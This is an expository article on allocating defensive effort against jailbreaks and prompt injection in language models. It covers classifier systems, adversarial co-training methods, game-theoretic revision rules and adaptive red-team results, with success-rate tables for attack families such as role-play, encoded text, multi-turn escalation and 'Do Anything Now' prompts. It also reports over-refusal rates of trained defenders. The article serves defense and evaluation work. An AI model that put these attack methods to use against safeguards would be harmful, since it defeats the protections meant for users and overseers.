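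A serious flaw here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites Anthropic's estimate that the newer classifiers increase computing by about 1%. That fits a system that uses 3.5% of the extra computing once needed, which was 23.7%.

The savings in computing are certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the older system's rate, testers would have found on average about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests. The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it.

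No contest participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools (the bypass in the last column of the earlier table). The jailbroken model can still be less useful to the attacker than an undefended one, because disguising requests and answers makes it perform worse. In a test of two such disguises, Claude's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce performance less.

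A second shared defense helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the same study, the probe and a classifier had less overlap in their errors than two classifiers did, and together they let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did.

A broad defense can also fail without any clever attack, and while it is off, attackers don't need a pattern that beats it. One contestant's report on the prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger lapse, in which classifiers against biological weapons were missing from contractors' exchanges with the models for 11 months.

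Anthropic has since added a layer that flags conversations for review instead of blocking them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the system blocked everything it flagged, that 1% would be 20 times the share of traffic that the final classifier system refuses. Because the assessment comes after the answer, a false alarm takes up reviewers' time instead of denying a user an answer. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

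### Broad training of the model itself

Safety training can be broad too. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use a method called AdvGame to train an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. It is trained to get the defender to help with harmful requests and avoid answering harmless ones. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose every round with a harmless request.

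The game isn't zero-sum because an attacker that gained whatever the defender lost could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal.

The table shows results for two small open models before and after this training. The first three rows use stored jailbreaks, and the fourth uses new suffixes that the team computed against each model. "Do Anything Now" is a well-known family of jailbreak prompts written by people.

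| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench jailbreaks succeed | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak jailbreaks succeed | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts succeed | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| Optimized suffixes succeed | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests not answered | 0% → 5.6% | 1.2% → 30.1% |

This is a good tradeoff for Qwen under most caps, but a much worse one for Llama than the first two rows suggest. An attacker who can choose among attack patterns still succeeds against Llama 42% of the time with "Do Anything Now" prompts, and the model refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. A cap measured on XSTest would not have revealed these refusals, because Llama answered slightly more of its harmless questions than before.

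After the broad training, Llama's worst remaining weakness is a single family of prompts, so the rule favors patching that family. Unreadable suffixes also need a separate defense, because Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable text. They suggest filtering out such strings.

Much of the benefit came from the variety of rewritten requests. When the attacker learned only to format requests correctly and did not improve after that, HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% under the full method. The difference on WildJailbreak was larger, 16.6% compared with 8.5%. Each training run used 16 high-end GPUs for up to 48 hours. A developer does this once per model, whereas a classifier uses computing power on every request.

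### Patching a broad defense

Anthropic faced both kinds of decision in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. It launched with an unusually large "safety margin", so its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered them. Blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused, which makes each false alarm less annoying, so the developer can tolerate more of them.

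According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on the classifier. Within two months of the launch, it had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from looser limits.

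Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities, and the US government restricted access to the model after learning of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier now blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic said the technique gave attackers nothing that weaker models couldn't already provide. The minimax rule would give such a pattern little or no effort, since its harm weight is close to zero. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterward also gives a jailbreak the lowest rating if it adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, however many tasks it works on. The patch makes more sense if lost access also counts as a harm, because the government lifted its restrictions only after working with Anthropic on the new classifier.

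## Revising the allocation as attackers respond

Attackers adapt once they learn about a defense, so the developer has to keep revising the allocation, though some ways of revising it are worse than leaving it unchanged.

### Chasing the last attack

Suppose the developer in the running example puts all 3 units each round into whichever pattern attackers used last, and retraining erases the earlier protection. Attackers switch each round to the best undefended pattern, so their success rate alternates between 60% with role-play and 40% with encoded text, averaging 50%. The fixed minimax plan would have held their success rate to 18.2% in every round.

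The cycle depends on earlier protection fading. If protection lasts and the developer adds 3 new units each round, the attackers' best rate falls from 60% to 40%, 20%, 7.5%, 5% and 2.5%, and keeps falling. Defending against the most recent attack then works fairly well. After 9 units, the attackers' best rate is 7.5%, compared with 4.5% under a minimax plan with the same 9 units.

Real training probably lies in between. If half the protection survives each round, chasing settles into a five-round cycle in which the attackers' best rate moves between 12% and 31% and averages 20%. If the developer instead divided the 3 new units the same way every round, protection would build up to 6 units, and the right division would hold attackers to 9.1%. The developer should therefore measure forgetting, by retesting old attacks after each round of training, before choosing how to revise the allocation.

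Defenders can also escape the cycle by responding to the whole record of past attacks instead of the latest one. Game theorists call this fictitious play. Each player assumes that the opponent draws from a fixed mix of options, estimates that mix from how often the opponent has used each one, and plays the best response to it. The table compares the two rules when retraining erases all earlier protection. It assumes that attackers always use the pattern that works best, and choose role-play if all three work equally well.

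| Round | Success rate if the developer answers the last attack | Success rate if the developer answers the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 60% | 24.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 60% | 18.2% |
| 8 | 40% | 21.2% |

By round 4, the record contains each pattern once, and the best response to that even mix is the minimax plan. Each later attack shifts the mix, but by less as the record grows.

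### Multiplicative weights

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the method in its title as a soft version of fictitious play. The developer keeps a weight for every pattern on the list, starting with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Divide each weight by the total of all weights, which gives a mix of attacks.
2. Find the division of effort that works best against this mix.
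3. Test the resulting defense against every pattern and write each success rate *s* as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each pattern's weight by e^(*ηs*), where *η* sets how fast the weights move, and return to step 1.

Attack patterns that often succeed gain a larger share of the training mix, and the others lose share. Lecture notes from the Indian research university IISc (2015) present the same algorithm as a way to combine forecasters, where every mistake lowers a forecaster's weight. Here the weights represent the attacker's choices, so a pattern's weight rises when it succeeds.

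Starting from equal weights solves the running example immediately, because the even mix is the attackers' equilibrium strategy. Starting from the log discussed earlier, with 70% role-play, 20% encoded text and 10% multi-turn escalation, takes longer. The best defense against that mix leaves success rates of 9.3%, 32.4% and 20%, respectively. With *η* = 2, the three weights grow by factors of 1.20, 1.91 and 1.49, and the new mix is 61%, 28% and 11%. The attackers' best rate falls from 32.4% to 25.7% in the second round, 22.3% in the third and 20.4% in the fourth. It then stays at 20% until about round 25, when multi-turn escalation has gained enough weight to receive some effort, and after that it approaches 18.2%.

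Regret measures how much worse a series of choices did than the best single choice would have done in hindsight. The best single choice for an attacker is the pattern with the highest success rate averaged over all rounds. The regret per round is that rate minus the average success rate of the mixes. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, the total regret after *T* rounds with *n* options is at most √(*T* ln *n* / 2), if *η* suits the number of rounds. The average per round is therefore at most

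√(ln *n* / (2*T*)).

The developer plays the best defense against each mix, so no mix can succeed more often than the minimax value. Even the best pattern's average success rate is therefore at most the minimax value plus this bound. For 120 patterns and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points. Doubling the list to 240 patterns raises it only to 16.6 points, but reducing it to 5 points with 120 patterns takes about 960 rounds. The bound covers the worst case, and the running example came within 2 points of the minimax value after five rounds.

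Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used an algorithm of this kind to give a simple proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and a provable way to solve a game approximately. The proof depends on several conditions:

- The game is zero-sum, and its results stay within a fixed range.
- The developer tests every pattern on a fixed list in every round.
- Each round's defense is the best one, or nearly the best, against the current mix.
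- The developer deploys an average over the rounds, because the guarantee says nothing about the last round alone.

In the running example, the developer can average the allocations from all the rounds into one. Effort has diminishing returns, so this average allocation does at least as well against every pattern as the separate allocations did on average.

Neural networks need not meet the last two conditions. Training usually finds a decent defense against the current mix of attacks, but there is no proof that it is the best one. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average their behavior. The developer could save the model from every round and draw one at random for each conversation, but an attacker who can retry freely will soon draw a model that his attack beats. For language models, the theorem is therefore a reason to keep taking old attacks into account and to shift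 weight gradually, but it doesn't guarantee a particular success rate.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives a different condition under which repeated revision settles on a final defense. The defender collects the attacks that the current defense provokes, fits the best new defense to them, and repeats. This process converges if a change in the current defense always leads to a smaller change in the next one. If the next change is always at most half as large, the distance to the final defense falls by about 97% or more in five rounds. The condition holds when attackers react only weakly to the defense. An attacker who always switches to the best pattern violates it, because a tiny change in the allocation can move all his attempts from role-play to encoded text.

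### Adding attacks that were not on the list

Multiplicative weights require a complete list of attack patterns, but attackers can invent new ones. The double-oracle method starts with a short list of attacks and defenses and adds to it only where necessary. The developer first solves the game for the short list, which gives a defense and a mix of attacks. The developer then runs two searches, called oracles. One looks for the attack that works best against this defense, and the other looks for the defense that works best against this mix. If either search finds an improvement on the current solution, the developer adds it to the list and solves the game again.

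Suppose the first solution is the minimax plan, which holds attackers to an 18.2% success rate, and the search then finds an unlisted pattern that succeeds 35% of the time. The new solution puts 1.45 units into role-play, 0.87 into encoded text and 0.68 into the new pattern, which holds all three to 21.9%. Multi-turn escalation gets no effort because it succeeds only 20% of the time even when undefended. If the developer had instead put all 3 units into the new pattern, role-play's success rate would have returned to 60%.

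If both sides have finitely many options and both searches are perfect, the method always reaches an equilibrium of the full game, often after adding only a small fraction of the options. Nobody has a perfect search for jailbreaks, so when the search finds nothing new, the list may be complete or the search may be too weak.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

Co-evolution replaces these searches with language models that learn. An attacking model rewrites requests, a defending model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. The attacker and defender both train by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. AdvGame, the broad training method discussed earlier, is one example. Three others show how researchers have dealt with cycling and narrow attacks.

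In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous, and then answers the rewritten request. It reasons privately in each role, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

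Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender gives every prompt a response that is safe according to the judging model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can therefore guarantee zero by always refusing, so it must score at least zero at equilibrium. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, so the strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

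The experiments support the idea that attacks stay varied when the defender also adapts. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic from the list of 35 in *WildTeaming at Scale*. With self-play, where both trained together, no tactic exceeded 30%. The attacker facing a fixed defender also began to change the intent of the requests it rewrote, and by the end only about 60% of its rewrites were still harmful or harmless as the original had been.

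In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for attacking and refusing, because a single model learning to do both gets contradictory updates. They first teach the attacker 20 ways to rewrite a request, since an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The two models then take turns learning, with one staying fixed while the other trains.

Their theory uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give is then safe, because a safe refusal is always available. This safety result follows almost directly from the definition. Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models.

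They also tested how much the attacker's learning matters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The harmless requests in WildJailbreak resemble jailbreaks, while those in XSTest are plain questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
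| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that stays fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that learns | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

On this test, the defender trained against a learning attacker let through more attacks than the one trained against a fixed attacker, but it refused far fewer harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time after training against stored attacks and 37.2% after self-play. But their stored attacks never changed, whereas the fixed attacker in *MAGIC* still wrote a new version of each request. Much of the protection may come from continually seeing new rewrites, whether or not the attacker improves. The AdvGame results fit this explanation on one of two tests, where training against an attacker that stopped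 learning early helped nearly as much as training against one that kept learning.

### Attacker collapse and defender forgetting

Yu and colleagues designed DACE to correct two faults in this kind of training. In attacker collapse, the attacker finds a few rewrites that score well and stops trying others, so the defender trains on only a small part of the problem. In defender forgetting, old attacks start to work again after the attacker switches to new ones. Forgetting produced the 60% and 40% cycle in the running example, and a method that always trains against the latest attacker risks the same problem.

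*MAGIC*'s attacker showed signs of collapse when tested on four models it had not trained against. Its average success rate fell from 43.9% halfway through training to 14.3% by the end, well below the 33.5% of a model with no attack training. The attacker in DACE improved from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same period.

DACE prevents collapse with a coverage reward. The system keeps an archive of successful attacks, sorted into the 120-cell grid of harms and styles, and uses entropy to measure how evenly they are spread across the cells. Entropy is highest when all cells are equally full. An attack's reward is the entropy it would add to the archive, divided by the most any single attack could add. Negative values count as zero, and a failed attack earns half the reward.

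If the archive held 6 role-play attacks, 3 encoded ones and 1 multi-turn one, another multi-turn attack would raise the entropy most and earn the full reward of 1. Another encoded attack would earn 0.19, and another role-play attack would earn 0. Dividing each entropy gain by the largest possible gain keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows, since one more attack would hardly change the entropy of an archive of thousands.

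DACE replays old attacks to keep the defender from forgetting them. Each batch of defender training combines 64 new attacks with 32 from the archive. The system counts each archived attack's successes and failures and uses these counts to estimate how dangerous the attack still is. It multiplies all counts by 0.9 each round, so old evidence gradually loses influence. It then draws a random danger level for each attack from the range consistent with its counts, and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This favors attacks that still work but sometimes picks one with little evidence either way, so a dangerous attack doesn't drop out because of one lucky refusal.

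The coverage reward broadens the range of attacks the attacker finds, while replay helps the defender keep its defenses against old ones. Without the coverage reward, the attacker covered only 34.7% of the grid, but the defender retained its defenses against old attacks about as well. Without replay, coverage stayed at 99.1%, but early attacks from the archive succeeded 3.4 times as often as in the full system.

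Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*'s. This gap overstates the difference in variety, because DACE's attacker rarely used most of the additional cells. The entropy of the two sets of attacks was almost the same, equivalent to using about 32 cells equally often for DACE and 29 for *MAGIC*. The labels also came from different sources, since DACE's attacker labels its own attacks and the team had to label *MAGIC*'s afterward.

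The next table compares the defenders, again for Qwen2.5 7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that finds and stores its own strategies. A multi-turn attack counts as successful if any of ten planned conversations produces the harmful output.

| Defender | WildGuardTest jailbreaks succeed | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Multi-turn attacks succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
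| No extra training | 36.5% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| *MAGIC* | 2.3% | 54.7% | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| DACE | 0.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 99.4% |

An attacker who can choose would hold a multi-turn conversation and succeed on 79.1% of requests. Even when each planned conversation is counted separately, DACE lowered the success rate only from 50.7% to 37.5%. The list of attack patterns omits such conversations because all 120 of its cells describe single messages. The problem looks solved on the stored jailbreaks in WildGuardTest, but the model that judged this test also supplied the training rewards, which may inflate the trained defenders' results. A different model judged AutoDAN-Turbo.

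AutoDAN-Turbo is also the automated attack against which DACE gained most over *MAGIC* on this model. Against TAP, another automated attack, the rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. The average gain across six tests was 11.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4.3 on Qwen2.5 7B. The AutoDAN-Turbo and TAP figures come from single training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also saved both models at several stages and tested every attacker against every defender. A developer can use such a grid to detect cycling. If a late defender does worse against an early attacker than the defenders just before it did, it has lost some of its earlier protection. In DACE's grid, no defender let through more than 1.9% of the attacks from earlier rounds, so there was no sign of a cycle. To get this additional protection, the defender also had to answer replayed attacks,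 which added about 25% to the model answers needed per round.

### Responding after an attack appears

Co-evolution is meant to find attacks before users do. A developer can also watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the classifier described earlier. Anthropic did much the same on a deployed model in 2026, when it retrained Claude Fable 5's classifier against a newly reported technique. Anthropic's move to classifiers that judge requests and answers together was a slower response because it required a new design.

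A developer can respond to each new jailbreak without losing protection against earlier ones by retraining the filter on every example collected so far. False refusals can increase as the collection grows, so the developer has to check for them again after every addition.

The value of a fast response depends on how quickly a successful attack does its harm. Suppose a new pattern with a 35% success rate appears every 30 days, and attackers' best other pattern succeeds 18.2% of the time. If the developer takes 3 days to reduce the new pattern's success rate below 18.2%, the attackers' best rate averages 19.9%. If it takes 15 days, the average is 26.6%. For harassment or spam, where every message does separate damage, this average is a reasonable guide to the harm.

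It is a poor guide when an attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts during the 3-day gap has an 88% chance of at least one success, and he keeps the answer even if the pattern is blocked afterward. An attacker can also keep a new pattern secret, leaving the developer no example to learn from. Rapid response is therefore better suited to stopping jailbreaks that spread in public than to stopping a few careful attackers who want dangerous information.

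### Attackers who mislead a defender that learns

A developer who revises the allocation based on observed attacks gives attackers a reason to mislead. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a security game in which the defender tries different schedules and uses the attacker's choices to infer what he values.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from either. The model assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, so he attacks A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

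Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and guards each half the time. The attacker attacks A, which is consistent with his pretense, and expects to gain 1.5, twice as much as before. The defender's average loss also doubles, to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to the maximin strategy, which maximizes the defender's worst-case payoff. The defender could have computed this strategy without observing the attacker. The manipulation therefore removes any gain the defender hoped to get from learning, but it can't push the defender below the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees. A developer who already uses a plan that guards against the worst case has little to lose.

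Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule for using what it learns. In the example, the defender could announce that whenever the evidence points to equal guarding, it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would then attack B. An impostor must also attack B to keep up the pretense, which gives him an expected payoff of only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by behaving honestly. This deterrent works only if the attacker knows the rule and keeps faking his preferences. Gan and colleagues do not consider attackers who drop the pretense once the defender has learned the false preferences.

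A single jailbreaker among millions of users has little influence on what a developer learns, but one who runs many accounts could flood the log with role-play attempts. A developer who trains for that mix would be poorly defended against encoded text. Fictitious play has the same weakness, since it also counts attempts. Multiplicative weights avoid it if the success rates come from the developer's own tests of every pattern. The developer can still search the log for new patterns to test, as long as they don't allocate effort by the number of attempts.

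## Testing the allocation against an attacker who adapts

An allocation implies a prediction about how often attacks can succeed. In the running example, the prediction under the minimax plan is that no pattern will succeed more than 18.2% of the time. To check this, the developer trains the model as planned, then lets testers who know its defenses attack it and change methods whenever they like.

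### Comparing the result with the plan

It helps to run three tests. In a repeat test, the testers write new attacks in the same style as those behind the original estimates. In an informed test, they study the defense and rework each pattern to get past it. In an open test, they can use anything, including patterns missing from the list. Suppose the first two tests give these success rates:

| | Role-play | Encoded text | Multi-turn escalation | Average | Worst |
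|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Repeat test | 19% | 18% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| Informed test | 24% | 41% | 20% | 28% | 41% |

In the open test, the testers find a new pattern that succeeds 48% of the time.

The repeat test matches the plan's prediction. If it hadn't, the effort curves or the spillover matrix would be wrong. When the testers know the defense, however, the worst rate is 41%. The average of 28% hides this, so the developer should report both figures, after retesting the worst pattern to correct for chance. The further 7 points in the open test come from attack patterns missing from the list, which more effort on the three known patterns might not stop.

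The 41% for encoded text has two possible explanations. Training may have protected the model only against the kinds of prompt it saw, or informed testers may be better at using encoded text, with or without the training. To find out which, the developer can have the same testers attack an untrained copy of the model. If they succeed 41% of the time there too, the training achieved nothing. If they succeed 80% of the time, the training roughly halved their success rate, about as planned, and the original estimate of 40% was too low.

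### Signs of misallocation

The informed test also shows where to move effort. Under a minimax plan, every pattern that receives effort should end up with the same harm-weighted success rate. Encoded text is at 41% and role-play at 24%, so role-play has too much effort and encoded text too little. Multi-turn escalation received 0.14 units, but an informed attacker would not use it, because its rate is only 20% and encoded text works twice as often.

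If the halving rule also holds against informed testers, the developer should move 0.46 units of effort to encoded text, taking 0.32 from role-play and the rest from multi-turn escalation. Role-play and encoded text would then each succeed 30% of the time, and multi-turn escalation 22%. The highest success rate would fall by 11 percentage points with no increase in total effort.

Some unequal rates are harmless. With 200 attempts per pattern, chance could easily produce the gap between 24% and 20%, but not the one between 41% and 24%. A pattern that nobody would use may still deserve effort if defending against it spills over to other patterns.

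Outsiders can sometimes see that a company has defended some areas more than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models against combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five fields. Of an expert's combinations, 10 were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear threats, the number of universal combinations was similar or higher for the newer model. This result makes sense if the developer considers biology much more dangerous than the other four fields. Otherwise, some of the effort should have gone to those fields.

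### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence on adaptive testing is *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. They used reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack, a gradient-based method, and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

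Eight of the 12 defenses protect AI agents that use tools. The team tested these on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in which text from outside is meant to divert the agent. The table shows results for seven of them, used with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasize the user's request. MELON runs the agent a second time without that request and compares the actions from the two runs. The other four are filters.

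| Defense | Stored attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
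| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

A developer who relied on the stored attack would choose MELON over Prompt Sandwiching, because it cuts the success rate from 21% to 0%. Against the adaptive search, the difference is only 6 points, and the agent completes fewer of its ordinary tasks.

The paper's summary reports a larger increase in attack success for the two prompting defenses, from as low as 1% with stored attacks to above 95% with the search. The 1% comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against such attacks and itself one of the 12 defenses. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate against it, and the search reached 96%.

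The attackers did better when they knew the defense. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A test that kept the defense secret from the testers would have understated the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points.

People did better than the automated search. More than 500 joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and in every challenge, at least one person succeeded. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people as a group succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

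The competition also shows why an average over testers is a poor measure. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense, but 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they tried. Nasr and colleagues warn that competitors' skills vary widely, so the developer should look at what the best testers achieve.

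### What this says about training on stored attacks

Three of the 12 defenses, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, train the model on a collection of attacks prepared in advance. The reinforcement-learning attack beat Circuit Breakers on 100% of harmful requests, and StruQ failed in every case the team tried. Training on stored attacks had also failed with image classifiers. Only training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has given them meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. DACE trains a language model this way, and it also protected poorly against multi-turn attacks, which its attacker never wrote.

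An allocation based on stored attacks can be wrong even if every calculation is right. The effort curve shows how fast the model learns to refuse prompts like those in the collection. If an attacker can reword those prompts and regain most of the lost success, the true curve is much flatter. Adding more examples from the same collection would make the plan look better without making the model safer.

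### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets, on the principle that a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker running out of computing power. The search could make up to 800 tries per scenario, more than most people pasting in jailbreaks would make. The team counted tries but didn't estimate the money or labor an attack would take. The medians in the table also leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so PIGuard's median of 46 tries understates the work involved.

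The 12 results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team mostly followed each defense's own evaluation, and those evaluations differ. The team tested two defenses, Circuit Breakers and an optimized protective prompt called RPO, against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injections. It left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, because the attack would fail by design in most of the scenarios, though such defenses suit only some tasks.

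Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded only 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense. The team believes a larger budget would raise these rates but did not test this.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the criticism to newer defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model. It argues that confidence in these defenses is premature because their developers also tested them on fixed attacks, and it runs an adaptive test on one of them, Progent.

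*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a program can detect a known secret much more easily than it can recognize dangerous advice.

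### What developers now publish

Some developers have begun to report how attackers' success grows with repeated tries, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic has included a section on adaptive attackers in different settings, with results from a live bug bounty.

The next table combines prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* with later ones from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the one-try rate would imply if tries were independent.

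| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

An attacker who keeps trying succeeds more often than the one-try success rate suggests, but less often than that rate would imply if the tries were independent. The developer therefore has to measure the success rate over repeated tries as well as the one-try rate.

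The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Averaging 0% and 57.1% would give about 29%, which describes neither setting. An attacker who can choose would use the graphical interface, so the next unit of defensive effort should go there if the possible harm is the same in both settings.

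### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try an attack 100 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were *p* and the tries were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3%, so the test can't rule out rates up to about 3%. More generally, *n* independent tries without a success can't rule out rates up to about 3/*n*.

If testers make 100 tries without a success, the true success rate could still be about 3%. An attacker with that rate who makes 100 independent tries has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, so the developer learns little from the test about attackers who try as often as the testers did. To be confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 10% chance of getting through, the developer needs about 2,850 test tries without a success.

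Even then, the result applies only to the attack the testers used. On AgentDojo, the stored attack failed against GPT-5 Mini in all 80 cases, which puts its success rate below about 4%. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the cases against the same model. As Nasr and colleagues note, failing to break a defense doesn't prove that it is robust.

The same caution applies to the best recent results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would do, fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable. For the 15,000 attacks without a leak, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.02%. That bound is only a rough guide, because an adaptive attacker's tries build on one another and so aren't independent.

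Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. They excluded methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They describe passing their test as a minimum standard rather than a guarantee.

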